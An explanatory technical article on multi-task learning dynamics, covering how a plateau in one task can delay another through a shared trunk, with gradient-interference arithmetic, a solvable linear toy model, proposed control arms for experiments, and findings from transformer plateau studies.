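# How one task's learning plateau can delay another task in networks that share representations

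## Plateaus, shared representations and the test for a delay

Multi-task learning means training one neural network on several tasks at once. Usually, the tasks share the same early layers, called the *shared trunk*, which turn an input into a list of numbers called hidden activations. Each task then has its own output head, a smaller set of layers that turns those activations into an answer. For example, a network that processes sentences might have one head that identifies a sentence's language and another that identifies its topic.

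*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) describes a known drawback of sharing a trunk in networks that must do two tasks in one pass. When tasks encode an input in the same hidden units, the network learns them faster, but running two of them together produces cross-talk and errors. These errors arise when the trained network is used. A less familiar possibility is that, during training, a long period without progress on one task may delay the learning of another task that needs the same part of the trunk.

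*Plateaus* are common in training. These are stretches in which a task's loss (the number that measures its error) or accuracy barely changes before improving rapidly. In *grokking*, a related pattern, the network fits its training examples early but starts to get unseen examples right only much later.

We date the end of a plateau by the task's *onset*, the training step at which the model's accuracy on the task first passes a fixed absolute threshold, say 80%. The threshold shouldn't be a fraction of the model's best score, because a model that peaks at 10% would reach half of its best at 5%, which hardly counts as learning. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in language models from four families and found that the order of learning agreed across models only under absolute thresholds.

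### What each task sends into the trunk

Training lowers the summed loss, L = L_A + L_B. Each task has a gradient, a list with one number per trunk parameter, which gives the rate at which that task's loss rises as the parameter rises. Each head receives only its own task's gradient. The trunk receives the sum g_A + g_B and moves a small step, of size η, in the opposite direction. Task B's loss then changes by about

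−η (|g_B|² + g_A · g_B),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The term |g_B|² is the progress B would make by itself. The other term is A's contribution, and it can have either sign.

The usual measure of agreement is the cosine between the gradients, g_A · g_B divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose a trunk has only three parameters, with g_A = (2, 1, 2) and g_B = (1, −2, −2). The dot product is 2 − 2 − 4 = −4 and both gradients have length 3, so the cosine is −4/9, or about −0.44. Adding A's gradient to the update makes B's loss fall at a rate of 9 − 4 = 5 instead of 9, which cancels nearly half of B's progress in that step. This is *gradient interference*, in which one task's update undoes or weakens another's. A cosine of zero would leave B's progress unchanged, and a positive one would add to it.

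A negative cosine between two tasks' gradients doesn't by itself show that one task is harming the other. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note that following the summed gradient is still the right way to lower the total loss. They expect damage when the conflict coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature, where the loss surface bends so sharply that a step helps the larger task less, and hurts the smaller one more, than one would predict from the gradients. The cosine can also mislead when the two gradients come from different examples. In a molecular experiment reported in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), researchers gave each task more and more separate examples. The cosine tracked the real relation between the tasks less well as the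 overlap in examples shrank.

In *gradient domination*, one task's gradient is so much larger that it makes up nearly all of each update. This can happen even when the tasks' gradients don't conflict. Suppose g_A = (30, 0, 0) and g_B = (0, 1, 0). The cosine is zero, and under plain gradient descent B advances as it would alone. But many training methods rescale the update. If the method sets every update to length 1, B's parameter moves by 0.033 per step instead of the 1 it would move if B were trained alone, and B stays that slow until A's gradient shrinks. Large imbalances occur in practice. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on three kinds of maths problem, sampled equally. Simple arithmetic had squared gradient lengths up to 33 times those of the others (about 5.7 times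 in plain length), even though it brought the smallest gains in the second half of training.

A *representational direction* is a line in the space of the trunk's hidden activations along which the network encodes one feature. A task's *residual* is the part of its target that the current representation does not explain. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that, for a linear trunk with one linear head per task, the gradient from a group of tasks to the trunk has norm at most 2√(λδ), where δ is the group's residual and λ is the weight of its strongest feature. As the residual goes to zero, this gradient also goes to zero.

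However, a solved task may continue to occupy the capacity it has taken. In *feature competition*, two features need the same limited hidden units or directions, so one displaces the other. In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of tasks on tiny networks and swapped the partners, with 100 random seeds for each setting. With a single hidden unit, one task averaged 72% training accuracy with one partner and 97% with another. With seven or more units, every task reached 100% regardless of its partner. These final accuracies show that the partner matters when units are scarce, but not whether it affects the timing of learning.

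The *gating delay* is how much later the network learns B when A is also in training than when A is removed or already solved, all else equal. If B's onset comes at step 10,000 when trained alone and at step 16,000 when trained with A, the delay is 6,000 steps. The delay can also be negative, meaning that the network learns B sooner with A. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes a task called "crossing" that a network could not learn alone but learned when paired with any other task in the set.

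### Five reasons why B might follow A

Suppose A leaves its plateau at step 15,000 and B leaves its own at step 16,000. At least five accounts fit those two numbers.

The gating delay takes its name from an account in which task A holds a direction that task B needs. Until the network solves A, A's updates keep turning that direction, or A's features occupy it, so B's updates cannot accumulate. In a linear model small enough to solve by hand, A's plateau determines when the network starts to learn B. However, a plateau in A's loss is not enough to explain the delay, because a flat loss often comes with a small gradient, and a task with a small gradient barely changes the trunk. For the account to hold, either A's updates must keep changing the trunk without lowering A's loss, or an early, partial solution to A must already be using the direction.

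Domination would produce the same two curves without any shared direction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the "Domino effect", in which one skill starts to improve rapidly just as another finishes, even in a model whose task directions were orthogonal.

A may instead have been a *prerequisite* of B, meaning that B uses the result of A and is hard to learn without it. In that case, B would have come even later without A. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested such a dependency in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. In ordinary training, attention between grammatically linked words appeared first, and success on grammar tests came soon after. When the researchers added a penalty that suppressed this attention pattern, the grammatical ability never emerged. The penalty also brought forward a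 different, earlier drop in the loss, which they attribute to a rival strategy. The attention pattern was thus a prerequisite for the grammatical ability and also competed with another strategy. The researchers could not have established either relationship with certainty by only observing ordinary training.

Another possibility is that both tasks could improve only after the same change in the trunk. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) links the plateau in transformers, the architecture behind language models, to hidden activations that have become similar to one another and to an attention map that forms slowly. The attention map sets which parts of the input the network uses at each position. If A and B both need that map, both will improve soon after it forms, the easier one first.

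Finally, B may be slower to learn, taking 16,000 steps whether or not the network also trains on A. Learning in sequence does not by itself show a delay, because any two tasks of unequal difficulty have onsets in some order, and among dozens of tasks a few pairs of onsets will fall close together by chance. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) gives an example of tasks that were learned in order without competing. A shared trunk learned multiplication, then a sum of squares, then addition, while the gradient cosines between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.28 and the tasks occupied separate directions.

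### Four training arms

To separate these accounts, one keeps the network and the training method fixed and changes only B's company. Each version of the training is an arm, as in a medical trial:

- B alone.
- B with A.
- B with A already solved, starting from a trunk that has learned A and keeping A in the mix.
- B with an unrelated task in A's place, its gradient scaled to the size that A's had.

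The table gives B's predicted onset in each arm, compared with step 16,000 in the run with A.

| Explanation | B with A | B alone | B with A already solved | B with unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A held a direction B needed | 16,000 | Earlier | Earlier | Earlier |
| A's larger gradient dominated | 16,000 | Earlier | Earlier | About the same |
| A was a prerequisite of B | 16,000 | Later, or never | Earlier | Later, or never |
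| Both waited for the same trunk change | 16,000 | About the same; later if A sped up the change | Earlier | Same as B alone |
| B was slower and A had no effect | 16,000 | About the same | About the same | About the same |

The column for B with A is the same in every row, so a single joint run cannot distinguish the five cases. Solving A in advance is not decisive either, because B is then learned sooner in four of the five. Only removing A separates a held direction from a prerequisite, since it speeds B up in the first case and slows B down in the second. To show a gating delay, B must therefore be learned later with A than it is either with A removed or with A already solved, and the delay must disappear when the unrelated task replaces A.

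The results in the table look much the same whether A is a prerequisite for B or only sped up a trunk change that B also needs. To help tell these cases apart, the researcher can do an extra run that supplies the trunk change but leaves A unsolved. The network should then learn B early if B needed only the change, and still learn it late if B needed A's result.

No known study has run all four arms on a large language model, though each of the less obvious comparisons has a precedent. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compared training on one skill with training on a mixture. A model learning to follow chains of logical assignments reached the same loss on the third link in 35.9% fewer steps when it also practised the first two. The paper defines prerequisites by such savings, which is looser than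 the definition used here. In its addition task, practice on the tens digit sped up learning of the ones digit by a similar margin, although the ones digit can be worked out without the tens. An earlier onset in joint training therefore shows that one task helps another, but not necessarily that the other depends on it. The mixtures also gave the target skill a smaller share of the examples. This makes a speed-up stronger evidence of help, but it could also cause a delay by itself, so a test for delays should keep the number of B examples per step constant.

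*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) provides an example of solving part of a problem in advance. An induction head is a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. The researchers fixed parts of this circuit in their finished state from the first step of training. When they supplied the first layer's work, the sudden drop in loss took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied only that layer's attention pattern, the loss curve kept much the same shape. The parts belonged to one task, so the experiment is a precedent for the method but not evidence of a delay between tasks.

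How thoroughly A has been solved also matters. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer that could answer either from examples in its input or by a rival strategy that relied on associations stored in its weights. They trained one network on the rival strategy alone, then transplanted its upper layer into networks that had to learn to use the examples in their input. Only layers taken after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences made that learning possible. An over-trained A could therefore look like an obstacle when a freshly solved A would have helped, so it is safer to take A's trunk from several points in its training.

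The width of the trunk can also mislead the test. In a narrow trunk, even an unrelated task uses up hidden units, so B may be learned late because too few units are left, which will look like domination. A may also keep its units permanently after it is solved. Repeating the arms with a wider trunk exposes both problems.

Each arm also needs several random seeds, meaning runs with different starting weights or data order. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and continued training on the same data. On a multiple-choice test, some runs stayed near 0% while others reached at least 25%, the score for guessing, with a gap between the two groups. With only one run per arm, the runs could fall into different groups by chance, which would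 look like a large delay. The spread is not always so wide. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that onset varied little across three seeds in each of six training set-ups. When some runs never reach the threshold, the average onset covers only the successful ones, so the share of runs that succeed should be reported with it.

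## A small linear model in which one task's plateau fixes when another is learned

It is easiest to look for a gating delay in a network whose training follows a formula, usually a *linear network*. The evidence here is therefore mostly derivation, with some simulations of small networks. Each layer of a linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the whole network computes a linear function. Training is still nonlinear because the output depends on products of weights from different layers, and these products create plateaus.

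### Late without being delayed

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved a linear network with one hidden layer. They split the training data into *modes*. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. Let u be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far. It is the product of a weight into the hidden layer and a weight out of it. If those two weights start out equal, then

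τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is one over the learning rate. The growth of u is proportional to u itself, so almost nothing happens while u is tiny. Once u is large enough it shoots up, and it levels off as it approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, and its flat early part is the plateau. The time u takes to go from u_0 to u_f is

t = (τ/2s) ln[u_f(s − u_0) / (u_0(s − u_f))].

If two modes both start at u_0 = 0.001, the network learns half of a mode of strength 1 after about 3.5τ and half of a mode of strength 0.5 after about 6.2τ. Under the starting weights that Saxe and colleagues assume, the strong mode does not delay the weak one, although the loss curve would look as though it had. Each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, and the strength of one mode does not appear in the other's equation. The weak mode would still take 6.2τ if the strong mode were deleted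 from the data, so its gating delay is zero.

The same can be true of nonlinear networks. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied networks that learn several parity skills. Each skill is telling whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 32-bit string is odd or even, and extra bits indicate which skill applies. In their model, each skill's strength is a product of two weights, as in the linear network, and no input belongs to two skills, so the skills don't interact. A skill's learning time is then inversely proportional to its frequency in the data. In their main experiment, the most common skill appeared about 13 times as often as the fifth, so the model predicts that the fifth's onset comes about 13 times later. They fitted one constant to a network that learned a single skill. The model then predicted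 when a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units would learn each of five skills, even though it includes no delay between tasks.

### What overlap in the hidden layer costs

Modes do interact when their directions overlap. In the full equations, each mode α has a vector a_α of weights into the hidden layer and a vector b_α of weights out of it. The incoming vector changes according to

τ da_α/dt = (s_α − a_α·b_α) b_α − Σ (a_α·b_γ) b_γ,

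where the sum runs over all the other modes γ. The expression before the minus sign is the growth described above. The sum is the competition term. If a_α overlaps with the outgoing vector of another mode, training pushes it away from that vector until the two are at right angles. The push is proportional to the square of the other vector's length, so a mode that the network has already learned pushes hard, and one still on its plateau hardly pushes at all. This kind of competition cannot by itself make a stuck task delay another.

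Saxe and colleagues measured the lag that competition causes. They trained networks from 100 random starting points, where the modes do overlap, and compared the time to half learning with the time the formula predicts. The simulated networks took longer. They plot the lag as a fraction of the predicted time and still judge the formula a reasonable approximation. However, this lag is not quite a gating delay, because it is measured against a formula rather than a second run without the competing modes, and because in the nonlinear networks it also includes the effect of a curved activation function.

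A rough calculation from the equation suggests why the delay is usually small. Suppose the vectors of the weak mode (strength 0.5) start at 60 degrees to those of the strong mode (strength 1). Once the network has learned the strong mode, competition removes the part of the weak mode's vectors that lies along it. The remainder has 87% of the original length and keeps growing exponentially at its old rate, so the loss adds only about 0.3τ to the original 6.2τ. With an angle of 26 degrees, the delay rises to about 1.7τ. This assumes that the hidden layer still has a free direction in which the remainder can grow. When two tasks at right angles share a single neuron, as in an example from Huang and colleagues, the neuron ends up representing the more common task and the network never learns the rare one.

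### A shared weight with two opposite targets

A large delay requires a different arrangement, in which two tasks need the same weight to have opposite values. The model below is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

Each task consists of producing one number. Task A outputs w + v and its target is 1. Task B outputs w and its target is −1. The weight w is the shared trunk, and v is a private feature that only A uses. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

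L = ½(w + v − 1)² + ½(w + 1)².

The tasks are compatible, since w = −1 and v = 2 solve both exactly. The shared weight starts at 0 and learns quickly, at rate 10. The private feature starts at 0.002 and is the product of two equal small weights that learn at rate 1, so it grows like one of Saxe's modes. Task B counts as learned once its error has fallen from 1 to 0.1.

Without A, w follows dw/dt = −10(w + 1). B's error shrinks as e^(−10t) and reaches 10% at time 0.23.

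With A in training, both tasks contribute to the gradient on w:

dw/dt = −10[(w + v − 1) + (w + 1)] = −10(2w + v).

Very soon w settles at −v/2, where the bracket is zero. B's error is then 1 − v/2, which stays near 1 while v is small, no matter how fast w can learn. So the time of B's onset depends on v, a feature that B doesn't use.

When w = −v/2, the equation for v, dv/dt = 2v(1 − w − v), becomes dv/dt = 2v(1 − v/2). Substituting u = v/2 gives du/dt = 2u(1 − u), which is the equation of Saxe and colleagues with s = 1 and τ = 1. Their formula gives a time of 4.55 for u_0 = 0.001 and u_f = 0.9. When w learns at rate 10, it trails slightly behind −v/2, which moves B's onset to about 4.7, roughly twenty times the 0.23 that B takes by itself.

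If v starts at 0.000002 instead, the formula gives 8.01, or about 8.2 with the lag in w. B itself is the same in both runs, with the same target, starting error and learning rate for its only weight. Each thousandfold cut in the starting size of v delays B's onset by ½ ln 1000, or about 3.5.

During the plateau, A's gradient on w is w + v − 1, or about −1, and B's is w + 1, or about +1. Both are as large as they were at the first step, but they cancel. Their cosine is −1, and B's rate of progress, |g_B|² + g_A · g_B, is 1 − 1 = 0. A can therefore keep affecting the trunk while its own loss is flat. Because the total update is almost zero, logging it alone would hide this conflict, but logging each task's gradient separately would show it.

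Tasks can be compatible even when their gradients cancel. A point is called *Pareto stationary* if some weighted average of the tasks' gradients is zero there (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026, *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*). Every best possible trade-off between tasks is Pareto stationary, but other points can be too when the loss surface is not convex. The model's plateau is very close to one of these other points, even though a solution with zero error on both tasks exists.

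### Changing how much the tasks disagree

If B's target is +1 instead of −1, the two gradients on w point the same way. The shared weight then goes to 1 twice as fast, B reaches 10% error at 0.12 instead of 0.23, and A needs no private feature. Sharing now helps, although the network, the learning rates and task A are unchanged.

A milder disagreement lowers B's plateau but makes it last longer. With a target of 0.5 for B, w settles near 0.75 and B's error on the plateau is only 0.25. But A's remaining error is also small, so v grows at a quarter of its former rate, and B's error doesn't reach 0.1 until about time 12. Whether this counts as a worse delay depends on the threshold, since B would reach a threshold of 0.3 almost immediately.

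Reweighting the tasks doesn't remove the problem either. Multiplying A's loss by 0.05 mostly moves the delay from B to A. B then dominates the shared weight and passes the 10% mark at about 0.5, but v, which grows only through A's gradient, grows about ten times more slowly, and A's onset moves from 4.6 to about 51.

### When the shared direction also has to grow

The model so far differs in two ways from the idea that a stuck task A holds back task B. Trained alone, A would have no plateau, because it would use w, which would reach 1 almost at once. In joint training, B causes A's plateau as much as A causes B's, and the two tasks leave the plateau nearly together because both errors are close to 1 − v/2.

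Both things change if the shared direction is also a product of small weights. Let w be minus the product of two equal weights, starting at −0.001, and let every weight learn at rate 1. Trained alone, A reaches 10% error at about time 4.2, by growing v, and B reaches it at about 4.6. When the network trains on both, A takes about as long as before, but B takes until about 8.5.

While A is unsolved, its gradient on w cancels B's, so w stays near its starting value. Once v is close to 1, A's error and its gradient on w are both nearly zero. From then on, w moves much as it would in training on B alone, so B's learning curve is delayed by roughly the length of A's plateau. As w moves towards −1, it disturbs A's answer, and A's error rises again to about 14% until v adjusts.

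The table shows when B reaches 10% error in both versions of the model, under the training arms described earlier. Times count from when B enters training.

| Training arm | w learns fast | w grows from a small start |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.23 | 4.6 |
| B with A | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| B with A, v starting 1,000 times smaller | 8.2 | 12 |
| B with A, after ordinary training on A | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| B with A, after training on A with w frozen | 1.3 | 5.4 |
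| B with an unrelated task | 0.23 | 4.6 |

The last row assumes plain gradient descent, without the rescaling of updates that can cause gradient domination.

The two rows in which A comes first show that solving A in advance can fail to speed up B even when the shared direction causes B's delay, so it isn't always a good test. In both versions, training A first brings B's onset forward only if w is frozen. When w learns fast, ordinary training solves A by setting w to 1. As soon as B enters, w falls back towards 0, A's solution is lost and the usual plateau follows. When w has to grow, A's gradient shrinks it during the advance training by the same factor by which v grows, which is about 500. B then starts from a direction about 500 times weaker, and regrowing it takes as long as the plateau that the advance training was supposed to remove.

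### Published accounts of the same mechanism

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give a more general account of plateaus, for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. They divide the neurons into active ones, which produce nearly all of the output, and dormant ones, which are still too small to affect it. Training then alternates between two phases:

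- On a plateau, each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that best matches the residual left by the active neurons. It grows at a rate set by how good the match is, a quantity that the researchers call its utility.
- When one dormant neuron reaches a size of about 1, it becomes active and the loss drops. The active neurons readjust together, which leaves a new residual for the remaining dormant neurons to match.

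The order of learning thus depends on which neurons activate first, and a neuron's activation time depends on its accumulated utility and the logarithm of its starting size. For v in the model above, this rule gives an activation time of 2.8 when v starts at 0.002, and each thousandfold reduction in the starting value adds 3.5.

The rule also explains why w stays small in the second version of the model. A dormant neuron that serves both tasks grows according to how well it matches the sum of their residuals. While A is unsolved, the two residuals are equal and opposite, so w accumulates no utility. w has something to match only after v becomes active and removes A's residual. Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure agrees with gradient descent as the starting weights and step size approach zero, but only for one simple family of linear networks. For fully connected linear networks,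 they conjecture that it reproduces the mode-by-mode learning that Saxe and colleagues found, and their simulations support this.

Celik and colleagues analyse the start of training, before the network's output has moved far from zero. They propose a training method that draws new random task weights at every step, but their main argument also applies to fixed weights. In their analysis of two tasks, every direction in the hidden layer has a number for each task that measures how strongly that task's data favours the direction. Each training step multiplies a neuron's component along a direction by the weighted average of the direction's two numbers, so small differences compound.

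For example, suppose a shared direction has the numbers 1 and 0.8, and a direction private to one task has 1 and 0. With equal weights, the averages are 0.9 and 0.5. After ten steps, the shared direction's squared size is larger than the private direction's by a factor of (0.9/0.5)^20, or more than 100,000. Sharing helps in this case. If the second task's number for the shared direction is −0.8 instead, the shared direction's average falls to 0.1, and the private direction's squared size is larger by an even greater factor.

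Celik and colleagues' formal theorem assumes that the numbers are never negative. They note that if the tasks disagree in sign, the average can reach zero, and training then erases the direction instead of just slowing its growth. Something close to this happens to w during advance training on A, and it affects timing because a direction that has shrunk needs extra time to grow back.

One task can delay another even without a plateau. In *GeoMerge-OPD*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study robots that must combine several skills in one network, such as walking while closing a door and standing still while picking something up. In an appendix, they work through an example with two tasks that share two weights. The inputs are (K, 1) and (K, −1), the targets are 1 and −2, and the output is the sum of each weight times its input. When K is large, the inputs are nearly identical and differ only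 in their small second entry, so the tasks push the first weight hard in opposite directions.

A single setting of the weights solves both tasks. But with K = 10 and a step size of 1/K², the first task's loss jumps from 0.5 to 1.1 after one step and stays above 0.5 until step 40. If that task were trained alone with the same step size, one step would almost solve it. The number of steps its loss spends above the starting value grows roughly as 0.4K². The average loss falls steadily during those steps because the weights enter the output directly and not as products. Disagreement in sign is therefore enough to delay a task. The plateau in the w and v model comes from the slow start of a product of small weights.

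The same appendix shows that detecting such disagreements requires gradients from the joint run, because training a separate network on each task and checking whether the resulting changes have opposite effects can't reliably reveal them. In its example, two such effects are strongly opposed, but the gradients in joint training conflict under only one of two input distributions. Their inner product is −199 under that distribution and +0.98, a slight agreement, under the other.

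### Assumptions that fail in larger networks

The most fragile assumption in the w and v model is that both tasks use w with the same fixed sign. In an ordinary multi-task network, B's head could learn to multiply w by −1, and the network could then set w to 1 and solve both tasks with it.

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derive exact solutions for a linear network whose output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. This is the limit in which the heads learn much faster than the trunk. In their equations, the targets affect a feature's growth only through squared quantities, which cannot be negative, so targets of 1 and −1 reinforce each other instead of cancelling. They find that the main behaviour persists when the heads learn at a finite speed.

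So opposite signs cause a delay only if the heads cannot correct the disagreement, or correct it only slowly. Language models are better candidates for this delay than networks with separate heads, because all of a language model's tasks use the same output layer.

Nonlinear activation functions weaken the theory in other ways. Saxe and colleagues tested a tanh network that followed the linear curves fairly closely, but they expected this to depend on the problem. A tanh network with small starting weights is almost linear, so the formulas may describe its early training well and then lose accuracy as the weights grow. Yang, Saxe and Latham extend their theory to infinitely wide nonlinear networks. They find that networks with the smooth function erf behave approximately as the linear theory predicts. In networks with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the hidden layer depends more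 on the geometry of the inputs and less on the targets. Whether two tasks end up on the same direction in a ReLU network may therefore depend more on how similar their inputs are than on their targets.

The w and v model has one shared weight whose meaning never changes. In a deep network, earlier layers keep changing what each later direction encodes, so two tasks that conflict on a direction early in training may stop conflicting once an earlier layer has learned to separate their inputs. The analysis by Celik and colleagues also requires the two tasks to share a set of perpendicular feature directions, a condition that generally fails when the parts of the hidden layer they use overlap at an oblique angle.

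The plateaus depend on very small starting weights. Kunin and colleagues limit their theory to two-layer networks and note that loss curves in practice often have no visible steps. They suggest that a smooth curve may still be the sum of many small transitions. If so, delays between individual skills could exist in a large model without being visible in its total loss, and researchers would have to measure each task separately to detect them.

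## What a transformer has and lacks while its loss is on a plateau

In the w and v model, a stuck task delays another because its gradient keeps pushing on a weight that both tasks use. It is less obvious what a stuck task could occupy in a transformer. Researchers have looked inside small networks during a plateau, and some have changed part of the network to see whether the plateau became shorter or longer. Nearly all of these networks were learning a single task, so any effect on a second task is inferred from the mechanism.

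A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or digits, and keeps a list of activations, called a *hidden state*, for each token. Each attention head moves information between tokens according to its own attention map. A small network called an MLP then processes each hidden state separately.

### Hidden states that become nearly parallel

The main task in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* is a moving-window sum. The input is a list of 16 random numbers between 1 and 16. The first output is a copy of the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17). The transformer has one layer with one attention head. It trains on 256 new lists at every step, so memorising them doesn't help.

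The loss barely moves between about steps 50 and 150, then drops suddenly. During the plateau, the network already has a partial solution, which copies the first number correctly but gets most of the sums wrong. Partial solutions also appear in other tasks. In multi-digit addition, the network correctly predicts the leading digit, which is always 0 or 1. When reordering a list, it produces the right items in the wrong order.

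The rest of the output is repetitive. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of the output numbers are the same as the next one. The hidden states behind them become nearly parallel, with an average cosine of about 0.95, which the researchers call *representation collapse*. Training causes both effects, since the untrained network shows neither. The hidden states are still distinct when they enter the attention layer and collapse only in its output. Repetition also seems easy to learn. When the correct answer was the first number repeated 16 times, the loss had no plateau.

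Hidden states with a cosine of 0.95 can still carry the information that distinguishes their tokens. If the states have equal lengths and differ in unrelated ways, a shared component accounts for 95% of each one's squared length, and the other 5% distinguishes the tokens. A second task that depended on telling these tokens apart would start with a weak signal, but so does the first task, A. Collapse therefore looks more like the lack of a change in the trunk that both tasks need than like a direction that task A uses.

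The researchers found the same collapse in Pythia, a family of open language models with public training checkpoints. Four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generated eight-token answers to 100 science questions. The average cosine between hidden states was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2, another open model, with 7 billion parameters, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These results are observational. They also suggest that collapse is brief, so it is unlikely to explain a skill that stays on its plateau until much later in pretraining.

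Not every plateau involves collapse. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary training with a method that sends errors back through fixed random weights. In one synthetic regression task, the ordinary networks predicted little more than a constant for about as long as those trained with random feedback, but they did not fully collapse. Collapse therefore did not determine how long the plateau lasted in that task.

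### The slow attention map

For the moving-window sum, the attention map matters more. The share of attention that falls on the numbers each sum needs rises gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and it is already rising while the loss is flat. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) describes a similar order in another one-layer transformer. The loss first fell while the attention weights barely changed, and the weights began to specialise only on the plateau that followed.

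Interventions show that the attention map helps determine how long the plateau lasts. When the researchers multiplied the attention on the needed numbers by 10 from the first step, the cosine peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95 and the network learned the task sooner. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the collapse and made the network learn much later. The plateau almost disappeared when they gave a new network trained attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) and trained only the later layers. When they supplied a trained MLP instead, the plateau remained.

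The factor of 0.5 imitates what a second task might do. If task A's updates kept pulling a head's attention away from the tokens that task B needs, B's plateau should lengthen in the same way. This is the most direct mechanism for a gating delay in these experiments, but nobody has tested it with a real second task. A model with many heads might also avoid the conflict by using different heads for each task.

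Other evidence links plateaus to attention and to structure in the hidden layer. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that longer contexts mostly lengthen the plateau. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports that adding structure to a network's representation changes how long grokking takes.

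### Heads that crowd onto one pattern

A transformer with several attention heads may at first use them all for the same thing. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a model with three heads to predict a token from the 12 before it. Those positions formed three groups, one much more influential than the others. One head per group would have been enough, but at step 60 all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

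When all the heads started out identical, the model learned only the first pattern. Yüksel and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that small differences between heads grow at most exponentially. Making the heads a thousand times more alike at the start therefore adds a fixed amount to the time they are guaranteed to stay similar. The starting size of v has the same logarithmic effect in the w and v model.

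Their equations also suggest how a head could remain occupied without any push from the task that occupies it. Let s be the list of a head's attention weights, which add up to 1. In the simplified model,

ds/dt = Π(s)² Vᵀ(G − P), with Π(s) = diag(s) − ssᵀ.

Here V is what the head does with the tokens it attends to, and G − P is the residual, the target minus the current output. If all the attention is on one position, Π(s) is zero and no residual, however large, can move the attention. If a head divides its attention 99–1 between two positions, that attention moves about 640 times more slowly than with an even split, for the same V and residual.

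If a second task, B, used this head, its residual would pass through the same factor. A head already specialized for part of task A would then respond very slowly to B, even if A's gradient had disappeared. An early, partial solution to A would already be using what B needs, which is one of the conditions for a gating delay. Task A as a whole is still on a plateau at this point, although the part that uses the heads is solved. Yüksel and colleagues studied the parts of one task, so applying the equation to a second task is an inference.

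### A plateau that exerts little steady push

Not every stalled task would pull on the trunk the way A pulls on w. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) uses a task in which each six-character string has K possible answers and a two-character selector determines which one is correct. A network that ignores the selector can do no better than guess evenly among the K answers, which gives a loss of log K, or about 3.0 when K is 20. The paper's small transformers reached this loss within a few hundred steps and stayed there for up to thousands more. For K from 3 to 36, the plateau loss averaged 1.01 times log K.

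The plateau's length depended on the number of training examples, not on K. With 10,000 examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it lasted about 3,950 steps. Nearly all strings made the transition together. With K at 10, none of 200 sampled strings had reached 80% accuracy about halfway through the plateau, but 99% had by one and a half times its length.

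By the time it reaches the plateau, the network has learned which answers belong to which string, and a second task about the same strings might be able to use that. The network also starts making progress on the selector before the loss falls. Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors between examples and found that this began to raise the loss about halfway through the wait for the transition.

Sahasrabudhe attributes this progress to a head in the first layer that routes the selector's information. Switching off this head midway through the transition raised the loss by 1.72 when K was 20, compared with 1.07 for the next most important head. When K was 10, the increases were much closer, at 1.41 and 1.30. Before the transition, switching off any single head raised the loss by at most 0.022. The shuffling test is good evidence of hidden progress, but these results are weaker evidence that this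 head forms during the plateau.

The task's gradient on the trunk is small because the gradients from the K answers to each string point in different directions and largely cancel. Successive changes to the weights were almost unrelated in direction during the plateau, with a cosine of about 0.04, but aligned at the transition, with a cosine of about 0.8. In the w and v model, by contrast, A's gradient on w stays large and keeps the same sign. A task that is stuck guessing among candidates is therefore unlikely to hold a shared direction in place through its gradient.

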